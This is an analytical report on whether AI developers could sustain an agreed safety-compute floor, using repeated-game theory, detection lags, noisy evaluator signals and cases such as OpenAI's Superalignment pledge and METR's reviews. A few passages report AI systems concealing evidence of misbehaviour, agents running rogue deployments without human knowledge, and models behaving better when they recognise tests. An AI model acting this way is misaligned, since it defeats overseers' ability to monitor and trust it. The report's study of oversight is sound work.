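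Doubt about the rival's character has a similar effect, and Fudenberg and Maskin used it to sustain cooperation despite a fixed end date. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) had already shown this for a player that gives a small probability, ε, to the possibility that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Once a self-interested player reveals itself by defecting first, both defect until the end. It therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain, and its opponent mostly cooperates too, because it gains from a long run of cooperation. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

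This holds in every sequential equilibrium, an equilibrium in which players' beliefs must also fit their observations. The folk theorem only permits cooperation, whereas a small doubt of this kind rules out defection throughout a long game. With the payoffs of the running example, the proof guarantees that a self-interested developer will imitate tit-for-tat while more than 8/ε + 2 periods remain. At ε = 10% that is 82 half-years, or 41 years, which is far too long to reassure AI developers. But Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose and describe a case in which players should defect only in the final round. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of play.

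The doubt can be indirect. Both players may be self-interested, and the second may know that the first is not a tit-for-tat player. If the first isn't sure that the second knows this, it still has reason to keep pretending to play tit-for-tat, and the second gains by playing along.

Other kinds of doubt sustain cooperation less well. Suppose a developer suspects only that its rival enjoys mutual cooperation, perhaps because the rival's leaders value safety for its own sake. If everyone knows that one of the two developers is purely self-interested, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. When each has this suspicion about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation.

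Doubt can also be harmful. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops developing, and learns only after a delay whether the rival has stopped. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed. Statements like these make it a little more plausible that a rival would cooperate conditionally, and the argument of Kreps and colleagues requires only a small chance of that.

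Developers must still be patient, even when reputation matters. Kreps and colleagues add up payoffs without discounting. In the impatient case, an endless future of mutual compliance is worth only about 1.5 units more than a future without a floor, while breaching a 10% floor brings 2.5 units at once. A developer that discounts this heavily would breach even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate.

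### When current stakes are unusually high

The analysis so far has assumed that the stakes grow at a steady rate. If they fluctuate, an agreement is hardest to sustain when they are high now and likely to be lower later. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner 1986) developed this idea for firms that collude on prices. In the model, all firms observe demand before setting prices, and demand in one period is independent of demand in the next. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom captures a larger market than usual, but the later price war costs it no more than usual, because future demand is the same on average.

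The firms can keep colluding when demand is high. In the working paper behind the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they charge the monopoly price until demand reaches a certain level, and above that level they lower it just enough to remove the temptation to cheat. If they could choose only between the monopoly and competitive prices, they would have to compete outright in booms. They would then expect less profit from future collusion, so they could sustain it in fewer periods.

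Developers could temporarily lower a safety effort floor in the same way. In the patient case, the future value of a 10% floor to each developer is about 8.8 units. A breach normally gains a developer 2.5 units, so the floor holds until the current half-year's stakes reach about three and a half times their normal level. At six times normal, a breach would gain 15 units and the 10% floor would fail. A temporary floor of 8.8% would still hold, and the developers could return to 10% afterward.

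Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for their theory in American industry. The most severe price wars among railroads carrying grain from Chicago to New York came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads shipped the most. Low rates may have attracted the traffic, but ice also closed the competing lake route for longer on average in those years than in the other four from 1880 to 1886. The theory doesn't hold in every case, though. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, higher demand can reduce the temptation to cheat, and a developer's choice of safety share isn't exactly like either case.

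Later work emphasized what follows the boom. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, studied demand that rises and falls in a regular cycle. The gain from cheating is greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude when demand is falling, because they then have less future profit to lose in a price war. Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, let demand switch at random between fast and slow growth. If fast growth tends to persist, collusion can be stronger during booms, since firms have more future profit to lose.

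### Developers close to automating their own research

A developer whose AI systems could soon do most of its research might face either kind of boom. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer, said in July 2026 that leading companies believed they could be close to that point. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, reports from the company's own June figures that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much per day as in 2024. These figures describe programming, which is only part of research.

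The temptation to breach the floor may peak when AI research is automated. Automated researchers can put diverted computing power to use at once, so a breach may bring much more than before. The future may also count for less, because the first developer to automate its research could pull so far ahead that its rival's later response would hardly affect it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as resting the business on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that believed this would expect to lose a lot by holding back at that point. If developers also knew when that point would come and expected the floor to fail then, backward induction would give them reason to breach it earlier.

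On the other hand, automation may start a lasting boom. If the stakes rise sixfold permanently, the gain from a breach and the loss from ending the agreement both rise sixfold, so the condition for a 10% floor doesn't change. Just before such a rise, the agreement would be unusually strong, because a developer that breached it would gain a small amount now and forfeit much larger benefits later. With the sixfold rise one period away, a δ of only 0.14 would support a 10% floor. Developers would also have more reason to comply if they believed that cutting safety at this stage made catastrophe much more likely. Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and concluded that developers should slow down.

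Which case applies depends mainly on whether the rival could still respond after the breakthrough. If breaching doesn't affect who wins, a 10% floor in the patient case with a lasting rise in the stakes fails only when the current half-year adds a chance of more than about 72% that the rivalry ends. An automated research programme that sped up progress by a similar amount at several companies would probably stay below that limit, but one that gave a single company a decisive lead within months would exceed it. A developer that could secure the lead by breaching would be tempted to breach even when the added chance of the rivalry ending was lower.

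### Stock-market listings, financing and control

Developers' finances offer some evidence about the other parts of ρ, most of it from Anthropic. Shareholders who want quick results could raise r, but Anthropic's structure partly protects its managers from that pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic's patience therefore depends heavily on the founders' patience.

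This protection may raise r a little. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock because of the company's public-benefit status, and a lower share price makes capital more expensive. Even so, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that days after filing confidentially to go public in June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided its global peers agreed and enforcement was possible.

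Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's own technology could put humanity at risk. A catastrophe on that scale could also end the rivalry between developers. The prospectus's risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about the size of h.

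Financing needs suggest a shorter horizon. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but if revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, the company would take in that much within two years. Anthropic was generating cash in the first half of 2026, so it isn't in immediate difficulty. But if growth faltered, it would need new capital to meet its commitments, and breaching the safety floor to bring in revenue quickly would become more tempting.

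## How long a breach can go unseen

The calculations so far assume that rivals see a breach and respond at the start of the next period, so the breacher benefits for only one period. In practice, rivals may need much longer. The detection lag, L, is the time from a breach until rivals can respond, and the breacher earns D throughout that time.

### The longest lag a floor can survive

Suppose that payoffs arrive continuously, so that C, D and N are rates of earning. A developer that always complies earns a total of C/ρ, where ρ is the effective discount rate. A breacher earns D until time L and N afterward, for a total of

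D × (1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ + N × e^(−ρL)/ρ

Complying pays at least as well when C ≥ D − (D − N)e^(−ρL), or e^(−ρL) ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). This is the earlier grim trigger condition with e^(−ρL) in place of δ. Taking logarithms gives the longest lag that the floor can survive:

L ≤ ln[(D − N)/(D − C)] / ρ

In the running example, D − N is 5 and D − C is 2.5, so the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69. A 10% floor holds with a lag of up to about 1.4 years in the patient case (ρ = 0.5) and about 4 months in the impatient case (ρ = 2). Only the product of ρ and L matters, so halving the lag helps as much as halving the discount rate. Halving the lag is also easier to arrange, because developers can agree to report more often, while no agreement can make them more patient.

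If the lag is too long for a 10% floor, a lower one may still last. The highest is

5% × (1 + 2e^(−ρL)), up to 10%.

With a one-year lag, the formula gives 11.1% at ρ = 0.5, so patient developers can keep the full 10%. At ρ = 2 it gives 6.4%, and each developer earns 8.7 units instead of 10.

| Detection lag | Highest lasting floor, ρ = 0.5 | Highest lasting floor, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 10% |
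| 6 months | 10% | 8.7% |
| 1 year | 10% | 6.4% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 5.2% |

For any finite detection lag, some floor above 5% is still self-enforcing, but its benefit may be too small to justify it. A 5.2% floor gives each developer only 0.18 units more than no floor, which is less than the 0.2 units lost to reporting and inspection in an earlier variant of the example.

An unpredictable lag deters better than a fixed lag of the same average length. The breacher discounts later earnings, so it gains less from a late discovery than it loses from an early one. If a breach has the same chance of discovery every day, a 10% floor holds for average lags up to 1/ρ, which is 2 years in the patient case and 6 months in the impatient one. Any chance that the breach is never discovered weakens deterrence. With a one-year lag in the patient case, a 10% floor fails if that chance exceeds about 18%.

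### When rivals learn at different times

Developers may also hear of a breach at different times, without knowing what the others have heard. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) showed that cooperation can be sustained despite such lags. In the paper's simplest case, everyone knows that news of any period arrives at most K periods late. The players then divide the game into K + 1 interleaved sequences of periods, called threads, and respond to a breach only in the thread where it occurred.

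Suppose developers decide every quarter and news arrives up to three quarters late. One thread consists of quarters 1, 5, 9 and so on, and by quarter 5 everyone knows what happened in quarter 1. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without a lag, with periods a year apart and a discount factor of δ⁴. When news arrives up to K periods late, the discount factor is δ^(K+1), so the minimum δ for cooperation rises to the (K + 1)th root of its no-lag value. In the running example it rises from 0.5 to 0.84, which agrees with the formula above for a one-year lag.

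When there are three or more developers, one that hears of a breach early has a reason to wait before cutting its own safety spending in response, because those that hadn't heard would think it was a second breacher. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* extends the folk theorem to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players, provided they eventually see each other's actions perfectly.

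Threads aren't enough if the lag has no upper limit or some news never arrives. For these cases, Fudenberg and colleagues proved two further results, both for players who are patient enough:

- With two players, almost any outcome that gives both more than their minmax payoffs can last. The news that arrives must be nearly always accurate, and very little may go missing. They did not know whether this extends to larger groups.
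- With any number of players and less accurate news, outcomes that all prefer to a one-period equilibrium can last if players can immediately tell each other what they have seen. The news must help to distinguish one player's breach from another's, and very little may go missing. A player that has long waited in vain for news must also be able to assume that somebody else has received it. A false report is then likely to contradict someone else's.

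An evaluator would help to meet these conditions if it reported to all developers at once, but not if it had to keep its findings from rivals, because they would never receive the news. The model also assumes that each piece of news identifies the period it concerns. Without dated records, a developer could hide a two-month breach by returning to 10% before an inspection. The results also do not cover capabilities that accumulate while the breach is hidden.

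### From breach to response

The lag inside an AI company has five stages: breach, trace, discovery, attribution and response. The first stage depends on how the agreement measures the floor. If the 10% floor is a quarterly average, a developer that spends 5% in the first month can say it will catch up, and nobody can prove a breach until the quarter ends.

A breach shows up almost at once in the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips and in staff transfers, but outsiders see neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The first public sign may be an unusually capable new model, but a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The advocacy newsletter secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*,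 notes that agents running on internal models already work on the research that will produce the next generation. A breacher could therefore benefit from diverted compute long before customers saw the result. Anthropic's pause on general releases, though a safety measure, lengthens the delay between internal use and release. Even after release, a strong model doesn't prove a breach, since better research could also explain it.

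A breach is discovered only when someone independent examines the trace, and reporting cycles largely determine when that happens. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

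Attribution means establishing that a low figure is a breach and not, for example, a different way of counting safety monitoring. A comparable investigation by METR took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined data that included training compute and headcount. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Calculating a safety share should be easier than measuring the speed of research, but investigators would still have to decide which work counts as safety.

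A company's public account can also hide how close it is to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. A developer near a 10% floor could similarly report that it was meeting the floor while its own staff were unsure.

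Finally, the response depends on how quickly rivals can change their plans. A rival that reassesses its compute budget every quarter may take up to three months to act on a confirmed breach, although cutting safety work from 10% to 5% is quicker than building it up.

The table below adds up the lengths of the stages, in months, for two hypothetical arrangements. The longer attribution time is based on METR's eleven weeks, and the other figures are assumptions.

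| Stage | Quarterly accounts, outside review | Monthly accounts, embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (until the accounts close) | 3 | 1 |
| Trace | 1 | 0 |
| Discovery | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 2.5 | 1 |
| Response | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10.5 | 6 |
| Highest lasting floor, ρ = 2 | 6.7% | 8.7% |

Patient developers could keep a 10% floor under either arrangement. For impatient developers, even the shorter lag of six months is too long, and half of it is the time they take to respond. If they could respond within one month instead of three, the total lag would fall to four months, just short enough for a 10% floor.

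### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The closest precedent for a floor is a promise that OpenAI made in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and committed 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the effort over four years. On 21 May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

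By the time of Kahn's report, the team no longer existed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned, and on 17 May Goldman (2024) relayed the news that the team had been dissolved. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI later maintained that the pledge had covered safety work across the company, not only that team, and that it was still keeping the pledge.

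The team knew about the shortage long before the public did. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and managers rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. The public lag was therefore between six and ten months. With a ten-month lag, the impatient developers in the running example could sustain a floor of at most 6.9%.

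Attribution took even longer and was arguably never completed. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, nobody could have proved a breach before 2027. With a four-year lag, even the patient developers could sustain a floor of only 6.4%. An agreement that specified each quarter's share and the total it is based on would avoid this problem.

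The case is evidence about detection but not deterrence, because no rival had promised to maintain its own safety spending in return for OpenAI's promise. OpenAI therefore had no agreement to lose by falling short.

### What could shorten the lag

Automatic compute records would be the cheapest way to shorten the trace and discovery stages. If every job carried a label and a date, an evaluator could check the safety share within days of each month's end. But the records would miss jobs with false labels and chips rented through another company. They would also be only as reliable as the systems that keep them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record their AI systems' actions as critical to security.

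Audits cover past periods, so a developer can't evade them by restoring its safety share just before the auditors arrive. But a breach can still go unseen between audits, and auditors depend on what the company gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review for METR as relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. An audit of that kind would probably miss an error in the company's own calculation of its safety share.

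Whistleblowers can expose a breach that false records conceal, as insiders did at OpenAI. But a researcher who knows how many chips one team received seldom knows the company's total, and as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will be able to notice that the work has moved. Staff may also be afraid to speak. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman called the provision embarrassing, said the company had never enforced it, and promised to correct it. Developers that agreed on a floor could exempt reports of a breach from any such clause.

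Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could reduce the time it takes both to discover a breach and to attribute it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as able to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. If a team lost its chips, they could ask why that same week. They might still miss a reallocation if managers disguised capability research as safety work, and a small group of evaluators can't follow every project in a large company.

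### Who has let evaluators in

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, calling them the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. He cited bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The consulting firm Accenture became the first partner on 18 September. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

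METR is more independent of Anthropic. It took no payment for its eleven-week assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received workspace and company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Under the older terms that applied to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it made no redactions.

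Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing information that could speed up other developers, but in a floor agreement those developers are the ones that need to know about a breach. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, so it might get around this by publishing whether a developer had met the floor and keeping the accounts secret. Rivals would then have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the evidence.

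OpenAI has partly followed suit. After Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding their work with outsiders. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, months before the new access began. METR's published list of work includes no standing access to any of Anthropic's rivals.

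METR has, however, examined several rivals at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR did not claim that such agents could take over, and judged that they would struggle to withstand a serious investigation.

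This finding matters for a floor because a company's own accounts would omit computing power that agents used without its knowledge. The report also shows one evaluator assessing four competitors, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated. Developers could add a count of safety compute to a later round, using shared definitions.

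## Noisy evidence of compliance and false alarms

Evidence of a breach can be wrong as well as late. An evaluator may fail to notice that a developer has cut its safety share to 5%, or may accuse one that has kept to 10%. The detection rate, p, is the chance that a review produces a bad signal when a developer has breached the floor, and the false-alarm rate, q, is the chance that it does so when everyone has complied. If false alarms are too common, the grim trigger can't sustain the floor, no matter how patient the developers are.

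### The condition with one noisy signal

Suppose an evaluator publishes one signal, good or bad, at the end of each period. The developers keep the floor until the first bad signal, then abandon it for good. While the floor lasts, each developer earns C − N more per period than it would without one. The floor survives a period of full compliance with probability 1 − q. If W is the present value of all this extra income, then

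W = (C − N) + δ(1 − q)W

which gives W = (C − N) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

A developer that breaches for one period gains D − C at once. The breach raises the chance of a bad signal from q to p, which costs the developer δ(p − q)W on average. Complying therefore pays at least as well when

D − C ≤ δ(p − q)(C − N) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

In the running example, D − C and C − N are both 2.5, so they cancel out and leave

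δ(1 + p − 2q) ≥ 1

With a perfect signal (p = 1, q = 0), δ must be at least the usual 0.5. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, a δ of about 0.59 is enough, so developers need only a little more patience when the signal is fairly good. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, δ would have to be 1.11, which is impossible.

Patience can't sustain the floor in the last case because false alarms destroy the future income that patient developers care about. Even as δ approaches 1, p must be more than (D − N)/(C − N) times q. That ratio is 2 in the running example, so a bad signal must be more than twice as likely after a breach as after compliance, and reducing q by one percentage point helps as much as raising p by two.

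A second evaluator can reduce false alarms. Suppose two evaluators review the developers independently, each with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, and the floor ends only if both report a breach. The combined rates are 0.25 and 0.09, and a δ of 0.94 is enough. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, which could help. But their errors would be independent only if they gathered separate evidence, since two evaluators who relied on the same faulty compute records would make the same mistake.

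### Punishing developers that have complied

When the condition holds, no developer breaches, so every bad signal is a false alarm, but the developers must still act on it. With q = 0.05 and half-year periods, the floor has a 40% chance of collapsing within five years even though everyone has kept to it. At δ = 0.9, W is 2.5 / 0.145, or about 17.2 units. As a discounted average per period, this adds about 1.7 to the 7.5 that each developer would earn without a floor, giving a payoff of about 9.2, compared with 10 under a perfect signal. Requiring bad signals from two independent reviews, each with the same error rates, would raise the payoff to 9.9.

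*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how such breakdowns can be part of a working cartel. The firms in the model can't see each other's output, only the market price, which also depends on unpredictable demand. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price, then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. This temporary breakdown is less wasteful than the permanent one assumed above.

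The firms know that nobody has cheated and that weak demand alone caused the low price. They compete anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would have reason to overproduce in normal times. Competing is also each firm's best response once it expects the others to compete. AI developers would likewise have to cut their safety effort in response to a sign of cheating that they believed to be false.

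Breakdowns of this kind can take up much of the time an agreement is in force. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and every breakdown lasts ten weeks. The firms then cooperate for an average of 40 weeks between breakdowns and compete for a fifth of the time. These breakdowns keep the cartel together, though outsiders might see them as repeated failures. Similarly, the collapse of a safety effort floor wouldn't show that anyone had breached it.

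### Choosing the alarm level

Firms in Green and Porter's model can also overproduce slightly, and the trigger price must deter this. Parties to a safety agreement face the same problem when they decide how low an evaluator's estimate of a developer's safety share should be to end the agreement.

Suppose one developer's share is known exactly, while estimates of the other's have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the estimates are then within 2 points of the true share. The table shows three alarm levels for a 10% floor at δ = 0.9.

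| Alarm if the estimate is below | False-alarm rate (q) | Detection rate for a drop to 5% (p) | Average payoff if both comply | Deters a drop to 9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 50% | 9.9 | No |
| 6% | 2.3% | 69% | 9.6 | No |
| 7.5% | 10.6% | 89% | 8.8 | Yes |

All three alarm levels deter a drop to 5%. A slip to 9% is much harder to detect, and it still brings the developer 0.9 units, over a third of the gain from a full breach. With the alarm at 5%, this slip raises the chance of an alarm only from 0.6% to 2.3%, an expected loss of about 0.35 units for the developer. Only the strictest level prevents small breaches, and it produces a false alarm about once every nine or ten periods.

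The developers could do better with a slightly lower floor, which weakens the temptation to breach it and allows a less sensitive alarm. A 9% floor with the alarm at 5.8% deters breaches of every size and yields an average payoff of 9.1. Green and Porter cite a similar result for cartels, which can earn more overall by giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter.

Lowering the floor doesn't always help, because it also makes a breach smaller and harder to notice. Suppose the poor signal, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, applies to a drop from 10% to 5%, and the extra chance of detection is proportional to the shortfall. Then under the grim trigger, no floor above 5% is self-enforcing at any δ. The earlier finding that there is always a self-enforcing floor above 5% therefore holds only if the signal is informative enough.

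### Why it matters who breached

The price in Green and Porter's model falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces, so the firms can only punish everyone at once. A single signal about all developers, such as an accident or unexpectedly fast progress across the industry, would have the same weakness, so every false alarm would make all of them worse off.

If each developer has its own signal, punishing one developer can benefit the others. With the earlier poor signal (p = 0.5 and q = 0.3), the agreement could require a developer with a bad signal to pay its rival 12.5 units. A breach raises the chance of having to pay by 0.2, so it adds 2.5 units to the expected payment, which cancels the gain from breaching. False accusations remain common, but each compliant developer receives as much as it pays on average, so both still earn 10 and the agreement continues.

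A payment of 12.5 units exceeds a full period's earnings, but everyone can see whether a developer has paid, so the agreement can end if it refuses. Given that threat, a developer with a δ of at least 0.83 would rather pay. With the better signal (p = 0.8, q = 0.05), the required payment falls to 3.3 units and the required δ to 0.57. Developers could also settle the debt without money. For instance, the one with the bad signal could accept a higher floor for a time while its rival kept to a lower one.

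Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a general version of this idea for games in which all players see the same noisy outcome and their actions affect its probabilities. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, if the outcomes distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

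The central condition requires some combinations of actions from which no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. The signal can be noisy as long as it carries some statistical information about who deviated. A single good-or-bad signal for the whole industry does not meet the condition, because a breach by either developer changes its probabilities in the same way. Separate signals for each developer do meet it, because a breach by the first makes a bad signal about the first more likely and does not affect the signal about the second.

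Like the earlier folk theorems, this one gives no minimum for δ, and impatient developers would still need accurate evidence. But if developers are patient, an evaluator that names the one in breach could be more useful than a more accurate measure of the industry's total safety effort.

### When each developer sees different evidence

Developers may also see different evidence about the same rival. One might learn from a job applicant that the rival's safety team has shrunk, while another sees only the rival's published research. Economists call this private monitoring. The leading example in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) is secret price cutting. A firm can't see its rivals' discounts, but its own low sales may be a sign of them. Sales also vary by chance, so a firm with low sales may suspect a price cut when the others don't.

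A developer has no good way to respond to a bad signal that only it sees. If it believes that everyone has complied, it will attribute the signal to chance and expect that its rivals saw nothing wrong. If it cut its own safety effort in response, that would look to them like the first breach. But if developers ignore private signals for this reason, those signals don't deter anyone from breaching.

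Reports can give developers a common record to act on. Matsushima and Kandori constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have seen, and they proved folk theorems for this setting. But players need an incentive to report honestly. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, pointed out that a player won't want to report evidence that also triggers a sanction on itself. An AI company that profits from a floor might not report a rival's breach, in order to preserve the agreement.

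Compte found that a third player can ease this problem, because the group may be able to detect a breach without a report from everyone. For three or more players, Compte proved a folk theorem based on the threat of returning to a one-period equilibrium. The same method didn't yield a folk theorem for two players, but two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Players can also deter breaches with less loss by delaying their reports, which links the choice of signal to the timing of reviews.

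Cooperation doesn't strictly require communication. Sugaya (2011) proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all games with private monitoring, even if players exchange no messages, as long as each player can receive enough different signals. The proof shows that very patient players could cooperate this way, but it doesn't give company executives a simple rule to follow, whereas a shared report does.

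An evaluator that published its verdict but kept the accounts secret would also turn private evidence into a common signal. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already work similarly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence.

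### What self-reports can and cannot prove

Cartels have often relied on reports from their own members. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, sent monthly sales figures to an executive at one of the firms. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less. This gave firms a reason to understate their sales, and one of them hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. The agreement was still largely successful.

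Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model in which firms report truthfully. Each pays the others for every unit it reports selling, which removes the gain from undercutting them. The cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, which discourages firms from understating their sales. A firm that hides a sale saves one payment but puts its future profits at greater risk. The scheme works if firms are patient and average demand is close enough to its maximum that honest reports of low sales don't cause too many collapses.

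Copying this scheme directly would be perverse for a safety effort floor. Developers would be tempted to overstate their safety effort, and to deter that, the agreement would have to become more fragile as they reported more effort. A simpler case in the same paper is a better model. When everyone knows the market's total sales, firms can tell that someone has lied if their reports don't add up to that total. Records from chip suppliers and cloud companies could similarly establish how much compute each developer has, and any use that a developer left out of its accounts would appear as a gap. Because each developer would have its own total, the gap would also show who had filed false accounts.

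Harrington and Skrzypacz also note that a firm can prove a sale by producing an invoice but can't prove that it made no other sales. A developer can likewise produce records of its safety experiments, but it can't prove that it ran no capability research on chips rented through another company. Auditors can therefore check the amount of safety work more easily than the total amount of research, which they also need to calculate safety's share.

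### The quality of available signals

Rivals can look for evidence of a developer's safety effort in several places, and each kind of evidence can make that effort look higher or lower than it is. System cards, one of the sources in this table, are reports that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and tests.

| Signal | Why a compliant developer may look bad | Why a breacher may look good |
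|---|---|---|
| Publications | It withholds findings that could help attackers or competitors | It publishes research from before the breach |
| Staffing | AI agents do much of its safety work | It keeps its safety staff but gives them few chips |
| Compute accounts | The definition leaves out useful precautions | It relabels capability work or omits rented chips |
| System cards | It reports problems that others don't look for | It tests released models well but neglects internal ones |
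| Outside tests | The tests expose a flaw that nobody knows how to fix | Its model recognizes the tests and behaves better during them |

Staffing would have been a poor measure of the effort OpenAI put into its Superalignment team, which had researchers but not the compute it had been promised. Publications, system cards and outside tests partly measure results, which depend on skill and luck as well as effort. Compute accounts measure effort more directly, but they count low-quality work the same as good work.

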